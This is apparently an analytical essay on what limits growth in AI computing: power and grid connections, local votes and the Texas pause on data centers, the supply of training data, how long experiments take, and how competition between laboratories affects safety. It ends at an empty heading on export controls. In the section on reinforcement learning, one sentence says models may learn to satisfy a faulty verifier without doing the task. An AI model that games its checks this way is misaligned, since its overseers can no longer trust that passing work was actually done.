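Most developers prefer to get power from the grid. Before connecting a large new site, the grid operator simulates how it would change the flow of power at peak demand and works out which lines and substations need upgrading. The developer receives a cost estimate and decides whether to proceed. If it withdraws, the operator may have to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue, because those studies assumed upgrades that will no longer be built. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that developers have withdrawn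 72% of the requests to connect power plants submitted in the United States since 2000. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. These figures don't cover large users of power, which go through a separate but similar process.

Some of the wait is avoidable, because operators plan the grid for peaks that last only a few hours a year. In *Bridging the Gap* (2025), Long and Lee of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute estimate that the US grid has 76–126 gigawatts to spare for users who can pause for a few hours during those peaks. A data center that paused for 100 hours a year would lose about 1% of its computing time, which would be worth it if the grid operator offered an earlier connection in return.

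A developer can also bring its own generators. When xAI's first data center in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines and planned to keep them as a backup once the grid connection was ready. This is harder to repeat at larger scale. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025 and turbines are scarce, so the IEA doubts that on-site plants are necessarily faster for data centers at scale. It expects on-site plants to supply 15–27 gigawatts by 2030.

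Solar panels avoid the turbine shortage. In a sunny place they produce about a fifth of their rated output on average, so supplying a constant gigawatt takes about five gigawatts of panels, plus about 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the night. Both can be built quickly. On Texas's main grid, peak solar output rose from 4 to 29.8 gigawatts between December 2020 and September 2025, and batteries went from almost nothing to 8.6 gigawatts by October 2025. A site without a grid connection would still need gas generators for cloudy weeks, or have to slow down.

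New nuclear plants take too long to affect the next few years. The last two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, which together supply about 2.2 gigawatts, took 15 years to build and cost \$36.8 billion (Saxena 2026, *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*). A data center takes about two years to build. Some companies want to put data centers in orbit to avoid this problem.

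### Whether power is the binding limit

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would build larger clusters if it could get the energy. In 2025 PJM, the largest US grid operator, failed to buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand, even though the cost of its auction rose from \$2.2 billion to \$14.7 billion in a year.

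The opposing argument is that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so buyers can pay more for it. The Abilene site should cost well over \$40 billion and draw 1.2 gigawatts, or more than \$33 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, roughly the useful life of the chips, that is about \$6.7 billion a year. Supplying one gigawatt for a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs \$0.7 billion, about a tenth of the total, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of computing by only about 10%. Even the solar plant in the table would add about a quarter to the cost of building the site, and its panels would outlast several generations of chips.

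By the same numbers, each month that chips sit in the building without power wastes over half a billion dollars of their useful life. This is why developers care so much about speed and would gladly pay twice the normal price for electricity to start a year earlier.

These positions are compatible, because the shortage is mostly of grid connections. US grid operators generally process connection requests in order of arrival, and a company can't pay to move ahead, however much its project is worth. Works in Progress therefore proposes auctioning faster studies of these requests. Paying more does help a company get turbines, panels and batteries, but when factories are already at full capacity, higher prices mainly determine who gets the equipment first. They can increase supply only as fast as manufacturers add production lines.

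Construction in 2025 and 2026 counts against the strong version of the first position. The largest sites went from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that the capacity of specialized AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months. Memory makers sold everything they could produce. If power had been the tightest limit on the whole industry, unused chips would have piled up and their makers would have struggled to sell more.

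Power still delayed some of these projects and probably reduced the total somewhat. Microsoft's late deliveries of capacity are consistent with this, although construction or equipment could also have caused them. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt sites faced delays. Small sites are useful for running finished models, but a laboratory would need dozens of them, closely linked, to replace one large site for training.

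Plentiful power does not guarantee large computing capacity. China has expanded its electricity supply much faster than the United States, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### Canceled projects

Local consent is a separate limit because a community can refuse a data center that has both funding and electricity. Electricity prices still affect consent, since fear of rising bills is one of the main reasons for opposition. A developer can easily afford a higher price, but its neighbors may not be able to. The IEA notes that data centers don't have to raise prices, and can lower them where a grid has spare capacity.

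Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist showing that local opposition led developers in the United States to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth \$85 billion over three years. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, \$85 billion would pay for about 2.6 gigawatts. The true figures could be two or three times higher, since some developers announce only the cost of the building and leave out the chips. Either way, the cancelled investment is small compared with what the largest buyers now spend in a single year. A count of cancellations can overstate the loss to the industry, because a developer may build the same capacity elsewhere. It also misses projects that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

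### The Texas pause

Texas has imposed broader limits on data centers than any town can. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the state's main grid, which ERCOT runs. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT then stopped its first group study of large electricity users and stopped allowing data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers.

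The agency was issuing permits again by November 16, but as of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed approving connections. Some news outlets had taken the permits to mean that the freeze was over. ERCOT's audit reports are due on December 10. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules.

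The August order restricts connections to the ERCOT grid but doesn't prohibit construction. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), it may not apply in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generate all their own power and don't connect through ERCOT. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider such alternatives. The September order closed off some of them by pausing air permits, which gas turbines need. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that once permits resumed, the agency approved one for a \$24 billion SpaceX data center.

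ERCOT's queue overstates how much construction is at stake. In August it held more than 1,800 projects requesting over 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record demand. Many of these will never be built. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it provisionally placed 204 projects with 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects with 302.2 gigawatts from the study. Even the top tier would add more than 70% to record demand, so some of these projects would have faced a long wait even without the pause. The pause most harms nearly finished sites that need only ERCOT's approval to switch on.

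### The votes of November 3, 2026

Towns, cities and counties in ten states voted on local data center measures, and each result applies only within that community's borders. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counts 41 measures, and voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Other trackers count 45 or 46 measures. No state held a statewide vote on banning data centers, although The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) gives the impression that whole states banned them. A proposed statewide measure in Ohio failed to qualify for the ballot.

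The measures differ a great deal in strength:

- Many cap a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Ordinary data centers fit under this cap, but New Carlisle is about 40 times too large.
- Some pause approvals for a limited period, such as 180 days.
- Others require voters or officials to approve large projects, or limit tax incentives and the use of farmland.
- A few are outright bans. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard each passed one with more than three quarters of the vote.
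- One measure in Kansas bans, for ten years, data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

Many projects already approved can go ahead, because state laws often protect rights developers have already acquired. The votes therefore matter mainly for sites that would have opened in 2028 or later. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans across the country had delayed only three projects totaling 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts due to come online by 2027.

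So far, local limits seem to move construction more than they reduce it, because a developer needs only one of thousands of possible host communities to agree. Thornton and Ford describe in *US midterms* how the developer Applied Digital first considered Fargo, North Dakota, then switched to Harwood, a nearby town of about 800 people. Construction began less than a month after residents heard of the plan. A year later, residents rejected a measure aimed at slowing such projects, the only such measure to fail that day.

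That becomes harder as restrictions spread from towns to states, because a state can close a whole grid. Developers could then go abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and notes that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract more. But projects take longer in most other countries, and the IEA notes that data centers in conflict zones have already been attacked. A developer that moves abroad would probably lose at least the time it had spent on its first site, and the chips may not be approved for export to a country that would allow the data center.

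### Delay or slower growth

A delay to part of the industry's construction costs the whole industry less time than it costs the projects affected. If a share $s$ of planned computing capacity is missing and the total would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, the industry falls behind schedule by

$$\frac{\ln\left(1/(1-s)\right)}{\ln 2.5}\ \text{years}.$$

Local bans delayed 2.3 gigawatts, or 6% of the 38 gigawatts due by 2027, which sets the industry back less than a month. If a quarter of planned capacity were missing, perhaps because Texas kept its pause and other large states copied it, the lag would be just under four months. Losing half would set the industry back nine months. The lag stays constant if the missing share does, and disappears if developers later build the missing capacity.

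A lasting slowdown in the growth of power would have a much larger effect. Computing capacity at the largest single site has doubled every seven months while its power has doubled every ten, so computing per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year. If that continues, total compute can grow 2.5-fold a year only if the power for AI grows about 1.75-fold a year. The chips in use at the end of 2025 would alone draw over 10 gigawatts. Five years of such growth would bring that to over 160 gigawatts, well above the average of 108 gigawatts that the IEA projects all data centers will use in 2030.

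Either the IEA's projection is too low or the growth of compute will slow. If electricity for AI triples in five years, as the IEA expects, it will grow 25% a year and compute will grow about 1.8-fold a year. A thousandfold increase in compute would take 12 years instead of seven and a half. Power alone would not account for the whole difference, because the projection is a forecast of what suppliers and buyers will do and already allows for shortages of chips and other equipment. The IEA also sees a chance of faster growth after 2030, once investment has relieved today's bottlenecks.

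The largest planned sites also suggest that growth may slow. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's level, it would be about 3,600 megawatts by then. But Epoch AI lists only projects already under construction, so a developer that started building in early 2027 could open a larger site by then.

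The most likely effect through 2027 is therefore a delay of a few months, because most of the sites due by then have their approvals and many have their equipment. From 2028, slower growth is more plausible than a stop. AI could shorten some of the waits, since grid studies are largely computer simulations, but it would have less effect on how long it takes to build a turbine factory or when a state legislature meets. These limits would not slow a software intelligence explosion in its first months, because the chips it would run on already have power.

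## Training data and the time that experiments take

A laboratory with enough chips and power still needs data to train its models and time to run its experiments. Extra money helps with both, but only up to a point.

### How much text a model needs

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The average prediction error, called the loss, roughly follows

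$$\text{loss}=\ell_0+\frac{k_1}{N^{u}}+\frac{k_2}{D^{v}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens, and $\ell_0$ is error that no model can remove. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term, so a larger model soon stops improving unless it also gets more text.

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind team trained over 400 models and found that the number of tokens should double whenever the number of parameters does, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays nearly constant because the exponents $u$ and $v$ are almost equal. Earlier models such as GPT-3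 and DeepMind's Gopher had used only one or two tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, which the team built to test the rule, clearly beat Gopher with the same compute and a quarter of the parameters.

Developers now go far beyond 20, because a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). But the rule still gives a baseline for very large runs. Since $N=D/20$, a run of $C$ operations needs

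$$D=\sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}$$

tokens. For the run of $2\times10^{29}$ operations that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, that comes to about 820 trillion.

### The forecast that text would run out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared such needs with the supply of public text written by people. The 2024 version of the paper estimated that web pages indexed by search engines contain about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10–40% of web text is good enough for training, but developers can usefully repeat that portion several times. After both adjustments, the stock is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens, half of what the run above would need.

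Training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* forecast that, if this growth continued, a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028 (the median forecast), with an 80% probability of this happening between 2026 and 2032. Using five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends would make it happen a year earlier. Epoch AI expected laboratories to find other data before then, and didn't forecast that AI progress would stop.

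It is too early to judge the forecast, because its median date hasn't arrived and leading laboratories don't publish the size of their datasets. The datasets that developers disclose have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. In 2024 the largest of them typically held about 10 trillion tokens. At the earlier growth rate, that would have reached 58 trillion by 2026. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 8.2 trillion, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) 10.6 trillion and *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 22 trillion.

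Leading laboratories also changed direction. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes widespread disappointment with GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. GPT-5 then broke the pattern in which each new GPT model was about 100 times larger than the last. Continuing it would have taken about $10^{27}$ pretraining operations and, by the rule, 58 trillion tokens. That is a seventh of the estimated stock, so OpenAI changed course well before public text as a whole could have run out.

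Text that is easy to collect may have been scarcer. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open datasets draw on, holds about 130 trillion tokens, of which perhaps 13–52 trillion are usable. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that AI had exhausted all human data. That claim is hard to defend for the web as a whole but more plausible for this archive.

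### Generated text

Much of the text in new datasets comes from other models. K2-Horizon's training data includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, among them worked solutions to 250 million mathematics problems and 259 million programming tasks. Some developers also alter existing material, for instance by expanding web pages or correcting solutions, as *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes.

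A model that generates text on this scale soon repeats itself. The K2 Team therefore built each prompt by combining attributes at random, which allowed 66 billion different prompts for programming tasks alone. They checked how varied the generated text was by compressing it, since repetitive text compresses better. They left most solutions unverified, reasoning that a mistake such as "2+2=5" makes one token wrong while thousands of tokens around it remain useful.

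Repeated training on generated text can also cause model collapse, in which each generation of models produces less varied output than the last. Mixing in human text or basing the generated text on real documents reduces the risk. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers from the company Pleias and several universities expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens. Their 600-million-parameter model was trained on less than a hundredth as much text as a similar-sized Qwen model, yet came within five percentage points of it on multiple-choice tests and within one point on open-ended questions. It did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge. Generated text can restate and connect what its sources contain, but it can't reliably supply facts they lack.

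These results mostly show how developers can catch up with stronger models. The Pleias pipeline learned from a frontier model, and the makers of A.X K2 used stronger open models to generate new data. A leading laboratory has no stronger model to copy. It can let its own model work longer on each problem and train the next model on the best answers, but then it needs a way to tell which answers are best.

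The quantity of text is a smaller problem. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while generating a token takes about two. A model can therefore generate the training text for a successor of its own size with about a third of the compute needed to train on that text. Developers can make up for a shortage of text this way, but they need extra chips to do it.

### Tasks with checkable answers

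In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program called a verifier scores the attempt, and training makes successful behavior more likely. The K2 Team trained separate versions of its largest model in five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and then merged the versions. Some tasks took place in a simulated computer, others with a search engine or a simulated user. Millidge (2025) reports in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that laboratories also pay for exact copies of websites such as Amazon's, where models can practice.

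This method doesn't depend on a stronger model. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learned by playing against itself, and the rules determined who won. AI can generate almost unlimited tasks in other areas where results can be checked just as mechanically, such as writing programs that have to pass tests.

The method fails when every attempt fails, because the scores then contain no information about what to change. It can also reduce the variety of outputs too much, as happened when the K2 Team trained its smallest model on mathematics. The team had to alternate mathematics with coding. Models may also learn to satisfy a faulty verifier without doing the task. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a verifier. AI can generate many business plans, for example, but no program can score them reliably.

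### Experts and records of use

AI laboratories can pay people to judge answers that no program can judge. Doctors, scientists and other specialists write questions, exemplary answers and explanations of their reasoning. In August 2025, Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that organize such work, each had yearly revenue of about \$1 billion, most of it apparently from AI laboratories.

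Paying people to write training data can fill gaps, but it is too expensive for producing text in bulk. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. If AI drafts the material and experts only check it, each expert can produce more, but the supply is still limited by experts' time. Millidge thinks the need for so much handmade material suggests that models still lack an essential part of general learning, and therefore expects general AI somewhat later.

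People's conversations with AI systems and the work of AI agents produce records that can serve as training data. Wider use produces more of these records. Cunningham and colleagues include this among the economic feedback loops, because a larger economy generates more data to train on. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will at some point need to learn from real-world interaction to surpass human knowledge of the world.

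Social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of older private records, but training on all of them would delay running out of training text by only about a year and a half. It would also violate users' privacy, and no single company has access to all the records. Records of AI's own work often end too soon to show results. A transcript shows what an AI system advised a company to do, but rarely whether the company was better off a year later, and generating more transcripts wouldn't supply that information.

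### Better data or better algorithms

Growth in algorithmic efficiency on a fixed stock of chips may depend on new data. Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. The main example is Qwen3, which is far more capable than Llama 2 from about two years earlier, though their designs are almost the same. Qwen3's developers trained it on more text, much of it aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. Millidge admits that the argument rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

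*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a similar experiment. The researchers combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to $10^{19}$ operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs 3.7 times.

Those two gains would multiply to 44-fold if they were independent. But the researchers measured a combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Either the gains overlap or the measurements are noisy. The models were also tiny, and small models benefit most from carefully selected text. Better designs may have contributed more by making very large runs possible, which a small experiment can't show.

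However, better algorithms would let developers get more out of the same text, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as a reason to think that data will not become a bottleneck. Their evidence is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analyzes over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper models progress as if each year's methods multiplied both the parameters and the text a developer had, and it finds that most of this gain came from using text more efficiently. For example, it attributes 17% of the improvement between a 2012 model and GPT-3 to data efficiency and 2% to parameter efficiency.

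The central estimates imply that a fixed body of text becomes about 2.5 times as useful for training each year. That would match the 2.4-fold yearly growth of datasets, so progress could continue at the old pace with no new text. But the estimate for text alone isn't statistically significant. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the gains come from algorithms that use data better or from better data, so their finding is compatible with Millidge's. According to the article on Patel's website, Ho has since suggested that most software progress might come from data quality.

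Whether training data limits AI progress depends on whether these gains can continue. Most of the datasets in the 2026 experiment are selections from Common Crawl, and selecting from a fixed archive can improve training data only so far. Further gains would have to come from generated text, new tasks or algorithms that learn more from each example. The experiment tested none of these. It also covered only pretraining, while many of the gains of the last two years have come from reinforcement learning.

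Automated researchers might be good at finding such gains. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that many past improvements in data are of a kind they could test just by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. But results from small models may not hold for larger ones. When the K2 Team compared three mixtures of data, the best one for models with 1.5 billion parameters was the one they predicted would be worst at 32 billion. Choosing that mixture would have done only modest harm, since the predicted gap between the best and worst mixtures at the larger size was about two points on a benchmark average.

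### Waiting for results

The steps of a training run must happen one after another, so extra chips can shorten it only so far. Epoch AI finds that the largest language-model runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

The reason is that a long run commits the developer to the methods and chips available when it began. Suppose these improve at a combined continuous rate $g$. A run of length $T$ that has to end on a given date then achieves effective compute proportional to

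$$T e^{-gT},$$

which is greatest when $T=1/g$. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold per dollar, $g$ is about 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around May 2027. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so that growth will slow unless developers use more chips at once.

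Faster progress makes the best training run shorter. If automated researchers improved algorithms ten times as fast as today, the same formula would give a run of about a month. Training time is therefore not a fixed obstacle to a software intelligence explosion. But on the same chips, a one-month run performs only about an eighth as many operations as an 8.6-month run, so the better algorithms have to make up the difference.

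Research projects also contain sequences that extra staff can't run in parallel, because each result determines what to try next. Suppose a team needs two weeks to design a new training method, four to write the code, three for a trial run and one to analyze the results. If AI does everything except the trial 100 times as fast, seven weeks of work take half a day, but the whole cycle still takes just over three weeks. In general, if a share $s$ of the time can't be shortened and the rest becomes $k$ times faster, the speedup is

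$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/k}.$$

Here $s$ is 0.3 and the speedup is 3.3. Even infinitely fast researchers would do no better. Twelve successive cycles would take 37 weeks instead of 120. But if the researchers could learn the same thing from a three-day trial, the speedup would rise to 20. They therefore gain the most by shortening the slow step, which is often possible in AI research.

Other fields offer fewer ways to do that. If a drug takes two years to design and six years to test in people, doing the design work 100 times as fast reduces the total from eight years to about six. A company could test a thousand drugs at once, if it found enough patients, but it would still wait six years to learn which ones worked and what to change in the next batch of drugs. Researchers can look for early signs, such as a change in the blood that predicts recovery, but to learn whether those signs are reliable,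 they have to compare them with the final outcomes of some trials.

Delayed outcomes also slow AI training. A model can complete up to 1,440 successive rounds of learning in a day if a verifier checks its answer to a mathematics problem in a minute, but only two in a year if it must wait six months for the result of a business decision. Running a million copies of the model adds examples to each round but doesn't increase the number of rounds.

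### Why progress may be uneven

AI could therefore improve very rapidly in mathematics and programming and much more slowly at work whose outcomes are delayed or disputed. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The research loop can continue as long as the narrow capabilities improve, so progress in algorithms could accelerate even if progress in broad capabilities did not.

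In the formula for self-sustaining growth at the start, the proportional growth rate of efficiency varies as $A^{\varepsilon-1}$ and rises when $\varepsilon$ is above 1. Suppose that each 1% gain in efficiency also reduces its percentage effect on broad capabilities by $\delta$ percent, perhaps because data for them is scarce. Broad capabilities then grow at a rate that varies as

$$A^{\varepsilon-\delta-1},$$

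and they accelerate only if $\varepsilon-\delta$ exceeds 1. With $\varepsilon=1.2$ and $\delta=0.3$, a thousandfold gain in efficiency makes algorithms improve four times as fast as before, while the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by half. These values are purely illustrative, since Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and nobody has measured $\delta$.

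They also call the division between narrow and broad a strong simplification. Faster progress in programming alone would have considerable economic effects, and skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to others. People learn to run companies from a few dozen important decisions, so it is possible to learn from scarce feedback. An algorithm that learned as well as people do from few examples would remove much of the obstacle, and automated researchers would have good reason to look for one. Copies of an AI system could also pool what they learn from millions of separate jobs, which no person can do.

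Pooling data helps most when outcomes are frequent, such as whether a customer's problem went away, and less when each outcome takes years. Some of the slow fields also affect the supply of compute. In chip manufacturing, for example, wafers take at least three months to process, so engineers who need to see finished chips before changing the process can complete at most about four rounds of experiments a year.

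## What competition does to these limits

A company with no rivals in AI development could wait for better data, more power or cheaper chips and lose only time, but a company with rivals may also lose its lead. In a race, each side gains by finishing first and fears losing more than it fears the dangers of haste, so all of them may hurry even if all would prefer a slower pace. Competition affects how much money goes into chips, who gets them and what the owners use them for, but it can't shorten the time a wafer takes to move through a factory.

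### A model of haste

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of caution $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ wins. Its AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is called enmity. At $e=1$, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

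If $\mu$ is large, the most capable team usually wins whatever the others do, but if it is small, a team can make up for almost any weakness by being reckless.

Suppose two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and both choose the same $s$. If one of them lowers its caution by a small amount $\epsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\epsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ on average and losing is worth $s(1-e)$, so the extra chance is worth $\epsilon se/\mu$. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it $\epsilon/2$. Neither team gains by moving when the two amounts are equal, which gives

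$$s=\frac{\mu}{2e},$$

or full caution if this exceeds 1. With $n$ teams, $n$ replaces the 2.

The calculation changes if both teams know both capabilities. If the stronger team leads by $\Delta$, the weaker one can overtake it only by being less cautious than the leader by more than $\Delta$, and would then get at most $s-\Delta$ instead of $s(1-e)$. That isn't worth doing as long as $s$ is no higher than $\Delta/e$, so the leader sets $s$ to $\Delta/e$, or to 1 if that is lower, which makes it less cautious when its lead is small.

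In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risk. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | $e$ | $\mu$ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
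| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

More enmity always raises the risk. Adding teams usually does too, but not if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, with $\mu=5$ and $e=0.5$, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. Surprisingly, information is harmful, and teams are most cautious when they know nothing about anyone's capability.

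The teams would all do better if they could agree to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't calculate how much they lose by racing, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's average payoff when all capabilities are known. For two teams with $e$ and $\mu$ at 1, the average payoff is one sixth, compared with one half if both teams were fully cautious.

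Some evidence suggests that people behave like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind in a simulated race, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their behaviour. However, a laboratory game is very different from a company with a board and regulators, and neither the game nor the model accounts for chips.

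### How racing changes the use of compute

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI laboratories, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory sets aside a fixed 5% of its compute for safety and chooses how to divide the rest between serving customers and research that makes AI more capable. Racing laboratories use 50% of their compute for this research and finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they would use 0.06% and take 69 months.

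Those figures are mostly assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would choose a 50% chance. The reasoning behind the gap is more useful. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. The cumulative hazard is close to the chance of catastrophe when that chance is small. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.083, about 33 times as much. This is mostly because each month of delay hurts its odds of winning, but also because it ignores the two thirds of the danger that falls on its rivals.

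Moving compute from customers to research speeds up progress only modestly. In the model, a laboratory that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% finishes in 22 months instead of 18, and one that raises it from 50% to 95% saves less than four months. This is because the pace of research rises only with the square root of compute, and compute doubles every six months however the laboratory divides it. A real laboratory that moved compute to research would also lose customers who help pay for its chips, but the model leaves out this loss.

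There also isn't much compute left to take from paying customers. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent \$8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with 27% going to serving paying users and the rest to training, research, free users and other uses.

Competition also divides the chips among laboratories and leads them to repeat one another's experiments, both of which slow AI down. If three equal laboratories merged, their largest possible training run would triple, a gain that would otherwise take about 14 months of chip production at 2.5-fold growth a year. Rivals limit the repetition by learning from each other's publications and hiring each other's staff, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, which would make duplication worse.

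Competition can speed up AI development even when more laboratories have to share the same number of chips. In Gan's model, two laboratories spend 11% of their compute on research and finish in about 28 months, while four spend 95%. The model gives each laboratory its own chips, so adding laboratories adds compute. If four laboratories instead had to share the chips of two, and still spent 95% on research, by Gan's equations they would finish in about 18 months, ten months sooner than two laboratories with the same chips.

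Competition also raises total spending on chips and power, because each company fears having too little compute more than having too much. But new chip factories take years to open, so this spending can multiply the supply of chips over a decade but not within a few months.

### Leads in chips and leads in software

Whether a race is stable depends on what produces a lead. Suppose the lead comes from having more chips. Rivals can see each other's data centers from space and usually have a year or two of warning before one opens. A company or state that is behind can catch up by buying more chips. If it starts with half the leader's compute, and its compute grows fourfold a year while the leader's grows 2.5-fold, it catches up in about 18 months. An agreement is also easier to check, since inspectors can count chips and measure the power a site draws. They would still need to find out whether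 the chips were training a new model or serving customers.

Now suppose that software determines who leads, and two laboratories have equal numbers of chips. One automates its research six months before the other, and its software starts improving eight times as fast as before, which was Davidson and Houlden's median forecast. If efficiency normally triples in a year, it improves 81-fold at the first laboratory in those six months and 1.7-fold at the second. The first then has 47 times as much effective compute. Getting that lead from hardware would have taken 47 times as many chips, which everyone would have noticed. Satellite images can't show software improvements, so the rival may learn of the lead only when a product comes out, or later if the leader keeps its best model to itself.

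A lead in software is also easier to lose, because an employee can take an idea to a competitor and a spy can copy a finished model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make them harder to steal. Someone who copied a model would still need chips to run it.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, hidden capabilities make teams cautious, but the teams choose only once and never have to keep an agreement. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose their speed repeatedly, and hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slow pace. Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more relevant to companies that would like to slow down together, because each has to be able to see that the other is keeping its word.

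### Export controls

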